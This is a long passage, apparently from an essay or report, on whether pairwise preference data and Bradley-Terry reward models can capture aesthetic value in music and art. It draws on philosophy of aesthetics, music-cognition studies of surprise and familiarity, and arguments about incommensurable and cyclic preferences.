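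Hedonists disagree about whose pleasure counts. On the most relativist version, each person sets her own standard, so a developer should keep each annotator's choices separate. Many hedonists instead take the standard from Hume's judges, understood as ideal critics whose sensibilities are perfectly tuned for aesthetic pleasure. Developers cannot recruit such critics as annotators. Mohan Matthen takes a position in between. He holds that a culture sets the standard for its own art by training its members to enjoy it, so annotators would need to have grown up with the art or learned its conventions.

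Painful art is a difficulty for the hedonist view that aesthetic value comes from pleasure. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* horrifies its readers, and pleasure seems the wrong word for what they get from it. Some hedonists reply that readers take a higher-order pleasure in a response that includes horror. Others widen the theory to cover any experience that people value for its own sake. Preference data fit the wider theory rather well, since it requires only that people valued the experience, whether or not it was pleasant. But the wider theory loses hedonism's simple explanation of why such experiences are worth having. Pleasantness seems to be a reason to seek an experience, while shock and despair do not, and saying that people value them doesn't explain why they should.

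### The case against hedonism

Susan Wolf objects that hedonism cannot explain why *Middlemarch* is better than *The Da Vinci Code*, given that most people apparently like the thriller more. Hedonists answer that a fully informed reader would enjoy *Middlemarch* more. Critics reply that if she would enjoy it more because she grasps its finer prose and deeper characters, she seems to enjoy it more because she sees that it is better, so its being better cannot consist in her enjoyment. A hedonist can insist that the prose and characters simply cause the greater pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that hedonists assert this without an argument. That is fair, but the critics also need an argument for their claim that she perceives a further quality of betterness.

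Shelley's own argument concerns readers who overrate a book:

1. Aesthetic value gives people reasons only because of the pleasure it offers.
2. A reader who misunderstands *The Da Vinci Code* may enjoy it more than she would if she understood it.
3. So she has an aesthetic reason to go on misunderstanding it.
4. But nobody has an aesthetic reason to misunderstand a book.

He concludes that pleasure is not the good we seek. A hedonist might reply that careless reading loses the reader more pleasure than it brings, because the same habits keep her from enjoying better books. That may often be true, but then her reason to read well depends on how much more she will read, and a reader on her last book would have no such reason.

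Hedonism is appealing partly because it explains why people seek out art. But Dominic Lopes suggests that some paintings by Chardin give pleasure only to visitors who are not seeking it. On the hedonist account, the pleasure is a visitor's reason to look, yet she would lose it if she acted on that reason. Hedonists can accept this and say that pleasure makes the looking worthwhile without being her motive. Van der Berg allows that reply but notes that it gives up much of what made the theory attractive. The example also matters for preference learning, because an annotator asked to pick the image she enjoys more may look at a Chardin in a way that prevents her from enjoying it.

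Critics also ask whether a drug that produced exactly the experience of hearing a symphony would be as valuable as the symphony. Most hedonists say that no drug could do so, because the experience is essentially one of hearing that symphony. Shelley thinks this is circular, since they explain the value of the symphony by the experience and must then explain the value of the experience by the symphony. He prefers to treat aesthetic value as basic. On his view, a beautiful thing merits being perceived as beautiful, and neither pleasure nor anything else explains why. Annotators would then have to report what a work merits, which is closer to "it is good" than to "I like it". Shelley admits that the arguments for his view are far from decisive.

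### Lopes: reasons that come from a role

Lopes bases his own theory on the variety of things people do for aesthetic reasons, such as hanging posters, choosing novels for a book club, preserving old video games and pairing dishes with wines. He holds that none of these acts is more central than the others, so a theory should not begin with a spectator enjoying a finished work. He adds that anyone who does something has reason to do it well, using the abilities she has, and that which abilities she can draw on depends on her role in a social practice. A member of the book club therefore has an aesthetic reason to pick a novel that will work for the club, even if she would enjoy another one more. Lopes calls this the network theory, after the practices in which people act together.

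Hedonists can reply that the club exists because its members enjoy reading and talking, so her reason still comes from pleasure. This seems right about many book clubs, but it is less obvious for someone who preserves a video game that she dislikes and few people will ever play. The network theory also has a problem, because doing well by the standards of a worthless practice is worth little, and the general duty to act competently does not show which practices are worth having.

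The theory implies that a choice in a dataset means little without a record of who made it and for what purpose. Suppose every DJ would play song A to fill a dance floor and song B to end the night. If half the comparisons come from each situation and the records do not distinguish them, A and B receive equal scores, even though the DJs agree on which song suits each situation. A prompt like "upbeat workout music" supplies some of this information, but it does not show whether the user is a runner, a gym owner or a composer looking for ideas.

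### Nguyen: the point is the activity

People who want correct beliefs in science trust experts and draw inferences from past evidence, but in aesthetic life they avoid both and insist on looking for themselves. Nguyen (2023), in *Art as a Shelter from Science*, argues that expert testimony and inference would work well there too. If so, correct verdicts can't be the main thing people want from art. Nguyen concludes that they want the activity of appreciating it, and have adopted rules against shortcuts to protect that activity.

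Aesthetic appreciation is something like a game. *Art Is a Game*, an essay from the London School of Economics, gives the example of a climber who tries hard to reach the top of a rock because the absorption clears his head. His day can be a success even if every attempt fails. Likewise, someone puzzling over a film tries to interpret it correctly, but the value lies in looking, searching and thinking.

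A hedonist can accept most of this and add that people value the activity because it is pleasant. Nguyen and his co-author Matthew Strohl count pleasure as one source of its value, and Matthen defines aesthetic pleasure as pleasure in effortful contemplation, so the two views are not far apart. A reply published alongside *Art as a Shelter from Science* agrees that the practice exists for the sake of appreciation, but denies that people need to adopt a goal they don't really care about to pursue it. Another difficulty is that a muddled film may provoke more interpretation and argument than a fine one, so the engagement account can explain why watching and discussing a film was worthwhile, but not which film was better.

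If aesthetic value lies in the activity of engaging with a work, a record of verdicts captures only the outcome of that activity. A more useful dataset would record whether people came back to a work, what they noticed the second time, how they argued about it and whether they changed their minds. Hours of attention alone would be a poor substitute, since a confusing plot or a catchy chorus can hold people's attention without giving them much to explore. Even a model that perfectly predicted a viewer's final verdict would not give her the experience of working it out herself, which is what she came for.

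### Does a judge need to have heard the song?

Many philosophers regard first-hand experience as a requirement for aesthetic judgement, not just a custom. Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle holds that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience and can be passed from one person to another only within narrow limits. Someone who has only read ten glowing reviews of a quartet can say that it is supposed to be beautiful, but if she says "it's beautiful", her friends will assume she has heard it. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a critic who calls a work "almost certainly" good sounds as if she had not experienced it. A reward model's verdicts are always probabilistic in this way, because its scores translate into chances that people will prefer one song to another.

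On a strict reading, the principle bars a model from making aesthetic judgements, assuming that it has no experiences. Kant would agree. He says that he must feel the pleasure himself, just as he tastes a dish for himself whatever the cook tells him about the ingredients. He also distinguishes the judgement of taste that this tulip is beautiful from the conclusion that all tulips are, which is a generalisation from many such judgements. A reward model generalises in the same way from hundreds of thousands of choices. Although it receives the audio of a new song and not just a review, it does not hear the song with pleasure if it has no experiences.

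Nguyen's view supports the opposite answer. If only a social norm keeps people from relying on inference, then inference can produce correct aesthetic judgements, and there is no reason to hold a model to that norm when it takes no part in the activity. The model would still lack aesthetic experience. Similarly, a cook who had lost her sense of taste could learn from measurements and her customers' reactions which soups had too much salt, but she couldn't enjoy the soup herself.

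Whether a model can make aesthetic judgements depends on what such a judgement is. If calling a song beautiful expresses one's own response to it, a model without responses cannot make that judgement. If it states a belief that can be true or false, a model might get it right. Even on the first view, a model could still represent aesthetic judgements, because representing other people's judgements does not require making any.

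The principle applies more strongly to the annotators, because on either reading a model's verdicts depend on theirs. Pooling their judgements can cancel out individual errors, but it can't correct mistakes that most annotators share or supply experiences that none of them had. Adding labels from another model therefore makes a dataset larger without adding any first-hand judgements.

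## Choosing a work and enjoying it

Even an annotator who listens closely to two songs supplies only her choice between them. Bentham and many aesthetic hedonists think the experience each song gave her is what matters. Her choice is good evidence of that experience only if people tend to choose what they enjoy, and psychologists have found several ways in which they don't.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

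In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguished two kinds of utility that economists had come to treat as one. Decision utility is the weight an option carries in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad an episode feels to her while it lasts, which is closer to what Bentham meant. Bradley-Terry scores reflect decision utility, since they come from choices alone.

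To measure the experienced utility of a whole episode, Kahneman and his co-authors add up how it feels at each moment. If $u(t)$ is the feeling at time $t$, an episode of length $T$ has the total

$$U = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt$$

This requires a scale with a neutral point, which Bradley-Terry scores lack.

People do not seem to keep such a total in their heads. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and other colleagues, volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. Most then chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman argued that people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted.

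The same habit could affect choices between songs. Suppose one 20-second clip gives a listener 5 units of pleasure per second throughout, a total of 100. Another gives her 3 units per second for 16 seconds and 9 per second for the last four, a total of 84. If she judges each clip by the average of its peak and its end, she scores the first 5 and the second 9, and picks the second even though it gave her less pleasure in total.

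That need not be a mistake, because adding up moments works better for cold water than for music. The last four seconds may be wonderful only because the first 16 prepared for them, so a listener can reasonably think the whole clip was better than the total of its moments suggests. Her verdict afterwards would then be better evidence of the clip's value than a second-by-second record of her feelings.

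### Wanting and liking

A person's desire to hear a piece of music can also differ from the pleasure they take in it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting something (being motivated to get it) from liking it (taking pleasure in it). He and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop seeking food but still make their normal facial movements in response to a sweet taste. People with addictions can show the opposite pattern, craving a drug they no longer enjoy.

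Something similar may happen with melodies. Omigie and Ricci asked one group of listeners how curious they were about how a melody would continue, and another group how much they were enjoying it. Listeners were more curious when the notes were more surprising, especially if the melody had been highly predictable until then. An annotator who hears only 20 seconds of each song may therefore pick the one she wants to hear more of, even if she enjoyed the other more.

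*A Theoretical Framework for How We Learn Aesthetic Values* offers a model of how people come to expect pleasure from a work. It identifies the aesthetic value a person places on something with the reward she predicts from it. After each experience she corrects the prediction $v$ by a fraction $\epsilon$ of the difference between the reward she received, $r$, and the one she predicted:

$$v \leftarrow v + \epsilon\,(r - v)$$

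Suppose a listener expects 6 units of pleasure from pop and gets 6. She expects 2 from free jazz but would actually get 8. She plays pop every evening, so her prediction is always right and she learns nothing about jazz. A streaming service's log would show a stable preference for the music she would enjoy less. If a friend made her listen to jazz, and $\epsilon$ were 0.25, her prediction would climb to 3.5, 4.6, 5.5 and then 6.1, so she would choose jazz herself after four hearings. The model also includes motivation, and learning slows when motivation is low and stops when it is absent.

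Comparisons between clips that a listener has played are better evidence than such a log, because she has at least sampled the reward of each. But if she is new to a style, one short clip may not be enough for her to learn what she could get from that style.

### Expectation and surprise

Much of the pleasure of music seems to depend on what listeners expect next. *Statistical learning and probabilistic prediction in music cognition* describes the usual theory that people learn the regularities of a style by listening, then use them to predict how a new piece will continue. Researchers model this with a program called IDyOM (Information Dynamics of Music), which learns from a large collection of music and assigns a probability to each possible next chord or note.

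Two measures follow from these probabilities. The surprise of an event is high if the program gave it a low probability $p$. The uncertainty before the event is the average surprise over everything that might come next, also called entropy:

$$\text{surprise} = -\log_2 p, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If one chord has a 90% chance and another has 10%, the uncertainty is 0.5 bits and the unlikely chord carries 3.3 bits of surprise. If one chord has a 40% chance and six others have 10% each, the uncertainty is 2.5 bits and the most likely chord carries only 1.3 bits of surprise.

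*Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal* (beim Graben, 2024) describes a 2019 experiment in which Vincent Cheung and colleagues tested how these measures relate to pleasure. They trained the program on about 80,000 chords from 745 songs in the American pop charts between 1958 and 1991. Then 39 adults listened to 30 of the chord progressions, 1,039 chords in all, and moved a slider to show how pleasant each chord was. Each chord lasted 2.4 seconds, according to *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure* (Cheung, Harrison and colleagues, 2024), which reanalysed the ratings. The 2019 team had moved every progression into C major and removed the melody and lyrics so that listeners would not simply respond to songs they knew.

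Listeners gave their highest ratings to surprising chords when they had been fairly sure what was coming, and to unsurprising chords when they had been unsure. In the example above, they would enjoy the 10% chord in the first context and the 40% chord in the second. The 10% chords in the second context are just as surprising as the one in the first, but they don't violate a firm expectation, and the results suggest listeners would enjoy them less.

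Later studies agree that surprise and uncertainty interact, but not on how. In *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music*, Gold, Pearce and colleagues had 43 people rate 55 unaccompanied melodies of about 30 seconds each. Listeners especially liked predictable melodies when uncertainty was high, as in Cheung's experiment. But they liked the most surprising melodies least at both levels of uncertainty, and the interaction narrowly missed statistical significance. In a brain-imaging study, *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies during naturalistic listening*, Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2023) found that 24 new listeners favoured the same two combinations as Cheung's listeners.

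Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés (2025), in *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences*, asked two large samples to choose between melodies and found what looks like the opposite. People preferred small surprises when uncertainty was low and larger ones when it was high. Part of the explanation may be that Cheung measured single chords. A chord can stand out as surprising when the music around it is predictable, but a melody full of surprises has little predictable music in it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Gold and colleagues also averaged over whole melodies.

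The brain evidence is also unsettled. In Cheung's experiment, activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, followed uncertainty alone, not the interaction that predicted pleasure. In the Max Planck Society's *The science of a billboard hit song* (2019), his co-author Stefan Koelsch suggests that this region may not drive the experience of pleasure itself. That would fit a role in wanting more than in liking. But Gold and colleagues' imaging study found that activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, did reflect the interaction.

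### The inverted U

An older and simpler idea is that people most enjoy music of moderate complexity. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed in the 1970s that pleasure rises as a work becomes more novel or complex, reaches a peak and then falls, forming an upside-down U. For example, most adults find a nursery rhyme too simple to be interesting and a random string of notes too confusing.

How well the evidence supports this depends on what counts as support. In *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, Chmiel and Schubert reviewed 57 studies from 115 years and judged 50 of them compatible with the curve. Gold and colleagues count only 15 of the same 57 as having found it. The counts differ largely because Chmiel and Schubert also accept studies that show only part of the curve, such as a rise in liking with no fall. This is reasonable if a study used only simple music, but it makes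 the theory hard to refute, since almost any trend matches one side of the curve.

Gold and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing melodies that ranged widely in predictability, and they found an inverted U. The bend was slight, though. Their best model explained 26.3% of the variation in liking, compared with 25.3% for a straight-line version. *From prediction to pleasure* (Divarco, 2026) also reports an inverted U, in 100 people who chose between melodies during brain scans.

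A reward model could easily learn a score that rises and then falls with complexity, but how complex a piece seems depends on what the listener already knows. A bebop solo that bewilders a newcomer may be routine to a jazz pianist, yet a model that receives only a prompt and a recording has to give it the same score for both.

Familiarity could also change how a single listener ranks two songs. Suppose that her pleasure from a song is $10 - (c - 5)^2$, where $c$ is how complex the song seems to her, and that each hearing lowers $c$ by 1. A song that starts at 5 gives her 10, 9, 6 and 1 units of pleasure over four hearings, while one that starts at 8 gives her 1, 6, 9 and 10. She would choose the first song after hearing each once and the second after hearing each three times.

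In the only direct test of this, Gold and colleagues played 12 melodies seven times each to another 27 people in a single sitting. Liking fell with repetition, but the preferred level of complexity did not detectably change. The shift in the example therefore remains an unconfirmed prediction of the theory, although seven hearings in one session may have been too few, or too close together, for a difficult piece to become clear.

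### Different listeners, and some who feel nothing

Individual listeners differ widely from the average curve. When Gold and colleagues fitted the curve to each of their 43 listeners separately, it had the expected shape for 31. It explained 12% of the variation in a typical listener's ratings, with a range from under 1% to 42%. *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences* (Hidaka, Imasato and colleagues, 2026) cites Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés for the finding that the best balance between predictability and uncertainty differs substantially between individuals and is moderately stable over time. Neither musical training nor how much jazz people said they listened to explained the differences.

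Other studies do find effects of expertise, but in different directions. *Music and awe* cites an experiment in which non-musicians liked simple chords best and musicians preferred more complex ones. In Gold and colleagues' main study, the more musically sophisticated listeners tended to prefer more predictable melodies. A developer therefore could not work out each annotator's best balance from her years of musical training.

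Some people get almost no pleasure from music. *Dissociation between Musical and Monetary Reward Responses in Specific Musical Anhedonia* (Mas-Herrero et al., 2014) describes a group of healthy people who were not depressed and perceived music normally, but who rated pleasant music low and showed none of the usual bodily signs of arousal when they heard it. They responded normally to winning money, so their general capacity for reward was intact. People with musical anhedonia also seem to learn music normally. PsyPost's *Psychological and neurobiological foundations of musical pleasure illuminated by new research* reports that two people with the condition became familiar with new melodies much as other people did.

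Someone with this condition could still work as an annotator. She can hear which singer is out of tune and which recording fits the prompt, and she may know which song her friends would like. Her choices could be as consistent as a passionate listener's, and nobody could tell from the fitted scores that she had enjoyed none of the music. The condition is uncommon and would barely affect a pool of 300,000 choices, but a milder form of the problem arises whenever a bored annotator picks the clip that sounds more professional.

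### Sadness that people value

In *Of Tragedy*, Hume asked why audiences take pleasure in sorrow, terror and anxiety, which are unpleasant in themselves. He thought that the beauty of the writing turns the force of these passions into delight. Sad music raises the same puzzle, and studies of listeners offer some clues. In *The Paradox of Music-Evoked Sadness*, Taruffi and Koelsch (2014) surveyed 772 people and found that sad music made them feel nostalgic more often than sad. In *The Pleasure Evoked by Sad Music Is Mediated by Feelings of Being Moved*, Vuoskoski and Eerola (2017) found that sadness contributed to enjoyment because it made the music more moving.

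*The Distancing-Embracing Model of the Enjoyment of Negative Emotions in Art Reception* (Menninghaus et al., 2017) starts from the observation that negative emotions are unusually good at holding attention, involving people deeply and staying in memory, all effects that artists want. The "distancing" part of the model explains why these emotions do not simply drive audiences away. People who know they are watching a play or hearing a song feel safe and know they can stop. The "embracing" part explains what audiences gain. A work can set negative feelings against positive ones, express them in beautiful language or sound, and lead people to look for meaning in them. Mixed states such as being moved also help make the whole experience enjoyable.

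With so many components, the model can explain almost any popular tragedy after the fact. But it has one testable claim, that negative emotion adds to how much people value a work. A rival view is that audiences put up with the sorrow for the sake of the poetry, in which case they would value a lament more if it were just as beautiful but didn't make them sad. Vuoskoski and Eerola's result counts against this, at least for music.

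A label of positive or negative feeling doesn't show whether people value a work. Suppose a classifier rates a lament −0.6 and an advertising jingle +0.8 on a scale from misery to joy. Both ratings may be correct without showing which piece people value. There are three separate things to measure: the emotion a piece expresses, the emotion a listener feels, and whether she values feeling it. Hidaka and colleagues built one of their simulated listeners from a classifier's estimate of how likely a piece is to be sad. That listener gives sad music high ratings, but its ratings don't distinguish a great lament from a dull one. Similar labels cause problems in image generation when scorers penalise negative emotion.

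Choices work better than emotion labels here because a listener can pick the lament without calling it pleasant. Listeners used Cheung's slider to rate pleasantness, so they could honestly mark a harsh chord as unpleasant and still be glad it was there.

Annotation may still put sad works at a disadvantage. Menninghaus and colleagues' account depends on the audience being in control, but an annotator hears whatever comes next in the queue. Someone who would choose a requiem in the evening may not want to hear one between two dance tracks in the morning. To test whether this makes a difference, researchers could let annotators hear sad pieces separately from other music and at a time they choose.

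### Giving reasons

Some developers ask people to explain their choices, as Kim and colleagues do on Music Arena. An explanation could show, for instance, that a listener admired a lament's harmony, but having to explain her choice can also change what she prefers.

In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home from a set of impressionist reproductions and humorous posters. Before choosing, one group wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while a control group did not. Students who gave reasons were more likely to pick a humorous poster, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice than the control group.

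Wilson and colleagues think that people who look for reasons notice the features that are easiest to put into words. It is easier to say why a cartoon is funny than why a garden by Monet is lovely, so looking for reasons favors the cartoon. The student's original feeling later returns, but by then they have chosen the wrong poster. This small experiment tested one kind of decision and does not show that reasons always mislead. An art student who can describe paintings well might be misled less.

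Wilson and colleagues' students gave reasons before they chose. If a website instead asks for reasons only after the vote, the request can't affect a visitor's first vote, but regular visitors who expect the question may begin to favour songs they can explain. Developers could avoid this by asking only a random sample of visitors for reasons and comparing their votes with everyone else's.

Hidaka and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by having a language model infer a listener's criteria from rankings alone. They used 16 simulated listeners, each with a fixed rule such as preferring a certain tempo or rising melodies, and ran the process 480 times. On average, the system closed 52% of the gap between the initial piece and a perfect score. Picking the best of an equal number of varied pieces, written without any feedback, closed 62%. The system's predictions about which unseen pieces a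 listener would prefer were close to chance. Real listeners' criteria are less tidy, so rankings without reasons may leave much of them undiscovered too.

### Seeing and hearing a work again

Repetition by itself can make people like things more. The psychologist Robert Zajonc called this the mere exposure effect in 1968, and Hargreaves (1984) treats it as the rising side of an inverted U, in which liking grows with familiarity and then declines. For *Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward*, researchers composed melodies in a scale that no established musical culture uses, so nobody could have heard anything like them. Across nine studies with 1,185 people, participants came to like the melodies they heard more often.

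James Cutting argued in 2003 that exposure helps explain why people favour certain impressionist paintings. He had shown pictures briefly during his lectures, and his students later preferred the ones he had shown more often. If exposure always worked like this, a liking for famous works would be weak evidence of their quality.

In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with paintings they considered bad. These were by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter known for cosy cottages with glowing windows. For comparison, they used paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais. The more often students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Exposure did not reduce their liking for the Millais paintings in the same way. Meskin and colleagues suggest that exposure gives people a chance to see what is wrong with a picture.

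This agrees with Hume's remark that some florid beauties please at first but soon lose their appeal. But the two painters' works may also differ in complexity. If Kinkade's pictures are simpler, viewers may just have tired of them sooner, as the inverted U would predict for any simple picture, good or bad. A fairer test would compare good and bad paintings that are equally complex.

The spacing of the hearings may matter as well. In *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*, Chmiel and Schubert played five pieces ten times each to 94 people over three weeks, and liking rose steadily with familiarity. Gold and colleagues' listeners heard each melody seven times in one sitting and liked it less with repetition. The pieces also differed between the studies, so spacing is only one possible explanation. Because liking can rise or fall with repeated hearings, a choice made after a single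 hearing reflects a listener's liking only at that point.

### Could better records close the gap?

The simplest way for developers to collect evidence closer to the experience of listening would be to have people hear whole songs before they choose. Their choices would then reflect a weak second verse or a late climax. But playing both songs in 300,000 pairs would take about 30,000 hours at three minutes per song, compared with about 3,300 hours at 20 seconds. Listeners would also still give one verdict at the end, based on a memory that gives extra weight to peaks and endings.

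Ratings collected weeks later would have captured the regret of Wilson and colleagues' students, and would also show which songs people tire of and which they come to like. But by then a listener's rating may reflect the summer in which she heard the song, and she has usually lived with only one of the two options. Similarly, a student's satisfaction with the poster on her wall does not show how she would have felt about the one she left behind. A developer could address this by assigning songs to listeners at random, but many people would then get music they never wanted.

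Bodily measures of pleasure do not rely on memory or words. Intensely pleasurable music can give people chills, with goosebumps and a release of dopamine. According to *Neural Mechanism of Musical Pleasure Induced by Prediction Errors*, researchers widely treat chills as a marker of the highest levels of pleasure, although films and speeches can cause them too. Such measures would distinguish an enthusiastic listener from one with musical anhedonia even if both made the same choices.

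Chills are much less useful for measuring quiet pleasures. A listener may love a gentle piano piece that never gives her chills, while a sudden loud noise will make anyone's skin react. Chills also don't show what a person is responding to, which could be the singer's phrasing or the memory of a funeral. If aesthetic value depends on what a work merits, as Shelley holds, a strong bodily response may come from a misunderstanding, and a critic with musical anhedonia could judge the performance correctly without any response.

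## Whether works of art can always be ranked

A listener may know two works well, enjoy both, and still think that neither is better. A reward model cannot represent this, because it gives each work a number and so must score them equally or score one higher. How much the model gets wrong depends on what she means by "neither is better".

A person who prefers neither of two artworks may be indifferent, meaning she finds them equally good, like two copies of the same print. She may be uncertain, meaning she thinks one is better or they are equal, but can't tell which. Or the works may be incommensurable, meaning neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reserves "incomparable" for the stronger claim that no positive relation of value holds between two things. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that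 some incommensurable things can still be compared. She calls them "on a par" and treats parity as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

Chang also holds that every comparison must be made in some respect. Mozart can be better than Michelangelo at something, such as chess, spelling or creativity, but he cannot simply be better. If a website asks an annotator only which song she prefers, she has to decide for herself in what respect to compare them, and she may compare the next pair in a different one.

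### The small-improvement argument

The main argument for incommensurability starts from a pair that seems impossible to rank and improves one member slightly. Chang's detailed examples are careers and drinks, but she supposes that Mozart and Michelangelo, compared for creativity, are also such a pair. Imagine an improved Mozart who lived to finish his Requiem. The argument then runs:

1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo.
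2. The improved Mozart is more creative than Mozart.
3. The improved Mozart is not more creative than Michelangelo.
4. Therefore, Mozart is not more creative than Michelangelo, not less creative, and not equally creative.

The second and third premises together rule out equality. If two weights balance, adding a gram to one tips the scale. Likewise, if Mozart and Michelangelo were equally creative, anyone more creative than Mozart would be more creative than Michelangelo.

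Critics ask how anybody could know that the premises are true. Perhaps Michelangelo is slightly more creative, and people are bad at comparing such different artists. Chang answers with an example about the taste of drinks. Someone tries a sharp coffee and a fragrant tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. She is the authority on how drinks taste to her, so it is hard to see what she could be ignorant of. Jeff McMahan objected, from experience with whiskies, that the memory of one drink fades before you have savoured the next. Chang replied by switching the example to two dresses hanging side by side. By the same reasoning, the argument is more secure for pairs of images than for pairs of songs, which an annotator has to hear one after the other.

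This reply works better for "I like it" than for "it is good", because nobody has the authority over how creative Mozart was that they have over what they like. Chang therefore describes a hiring committee that has studied everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither shows more talent. The members do not feel uncertain, and they believe they have positive evidence that neither is more talented. A careful committee can still be wrong, so this case is weaker than the coffee case. But anyone who thinks such judgements are always mistaken should explain why careful people keep making them.

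### Could "better" just be vague?

The premises may instead seem true only because "more creative" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the question. John Broome, writing in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), argues that all incommensurability in value is vagueness. On his view, it is neither true nor false that Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, because some acceptable ways of making "more creative" precise put Mozart ahead and others do not. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone does not rule out this explanation.

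Broome compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from purple to pure red. The purples are clearly less red than the orange, the pure red is clearly redder, and the colours in between are unclear. Moving through these unclear cases towards pure red, the case for calling each colour redder than the orange seems stronger than it was for the last. Vagueness explains this, because each colour counts as redder under more of the ways of making "redder" precise. If some of the colours in between were instead definitely neither redder, less red nor equally red, the case would apparently stop getting stronger among them. Broome thinks "better" is vague in the same way, though he calls the evidence inconclusive.

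Broome once had a more ambitious argument, which relied on the principle that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better. Luke Elson refuted this principle with an example from his own holiday preferences. He prefers large countries to ones that are not large, and cares about no other difference in size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is borderline, so Ireland is definitely not better than France, while France might be better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, but that would be true only if France were definitely large. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions.

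Chang's main reply to Broome is that people can settle a borderline case by stipulation. If a club decides that a certain man counts as bald, no question remains about whether he is bald. But if a jury stipulates that Mozart counts as more creative than Michelangelo, how the two compare still seems to be an open question. That seems right for artists people care about, although a defender of vagueness could say that the question feels open only because more depends on the answer.

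To establish parity, Chang must also show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, since he is clearly more creative. Chang holds that one small change in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, asks whether this argument is just another instance of the ancient paradox in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Chang replies that some arguments of this form are sound, such as the argument that repeatedly adding 1 to 0 always gives a natural number.

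She does allow an exception, in which a small change makes an incomparable pair comparable. Suppose a critic refuses to trade melody against lyrics, and ranks one song above another only if it is better on one count and no worse on the other. The critic cannot rank a song with 10 for melody and 9 for lyrics against one with 9 for melody and 10 for lyrics. But if the second song's melody mark rises to 10, the critic ranks it above the first.

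### What a forced choice does

Suppose a developer shows annotators pairs drawn from Mozart, the improved Mozart and Michelangelo, and requires them to pick the more creative artist in each pair. An annotator who thinks that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative still has to pick one, and her answer looks the same in the data as a preference. If such annotators pick at random, they might choose the improved Mozart over Mozart 90% of the time, but choose each of them over Michelangelo only half the time.

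No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these rates. An even split requires equal scores, so Mozart and the improved Mozart must each have the same score as Michelangelo, and so as each other. But the improved Mozart's 90% win rate over Mozart requires its score to be 2.2 higher. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives the improved Mozart about 0.58, Mozart −0.58 and Michelangelo 0.

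| Comparison | Data | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Improved Mozart beats Mozart | 90% | 76% |
| Improved Mozart beats Michelangelo | 50% | 64% |
| Michelangelo beats Mozart | 50% | 64% |

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best fit preserves each option's average win rate against the options in the data, which explains these numbers. The improved Mozart's real rates of 90% and 50% average 70%, and so do the predicted 76% and 64%. The model gets the averages right by spreading the error over all three pairs.

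Munos and colleagues also prove that when no scores fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs the developer sampled. If annotators compare the two Mozarts ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the model predicts that the improved Mozart beats Michelangelo 73% of the time. If they compare the two Mozarts a tenth as often, it predicts 53%, even though their preferences are the same.

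The problem remains even if the splits are not exactly even, and whether Chang or Broome is right. If finishing the Requiem won over a few people and raised Mozart's rate against Michelangelo from 50% to 52%, the implied gap between the two Mozarts would be 0.08, still far below 2.2.

However, annotators with complete rankings could produce similar figures, because a difference in quality is easier to notice between two nearly identical works than between a symphony and a statue, even when it is equally large. The data therefore show that the size of a score gap cannot by itself explain how reliably people choose, but they don't prove that the works are incommensurable.

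Training can turn the compromise into a strong bias. Suppose a generator starts out producing these three equally often. RLHF reweights each one by $e^{r/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the trained generator would produce the improved Mozart 99.7% of the time, even though annotators were evenly split between him and Michelangelo.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

A person with cyclic preferences has an answer for every pair, but her answers go round in a circle: she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen when she judges by several criteria. Suppose she gives three songs these marks, and prefers whichever of two songs is better on more criteria:

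| Song | Melody | Voice | Lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Suppose a listener marks three songs on melody, voice and lyrics, and prefers whichever of two songs has the higher mark on at least two of these. A beats B on melody and lyrics, B beats C on voice and lyrics, and C beats A on melody and voice, so her preferences form a cycle. If she added up the marks instead, every song would get 15 and she would be indifferent.

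Munos and colleagues use the same numbers for three people rather than three criteria. Each person has a consistent ranking, but pooling their preferences produces the familiar cycle. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all the options equal scores, whether the cycle belongs to one person or comes from pooling.

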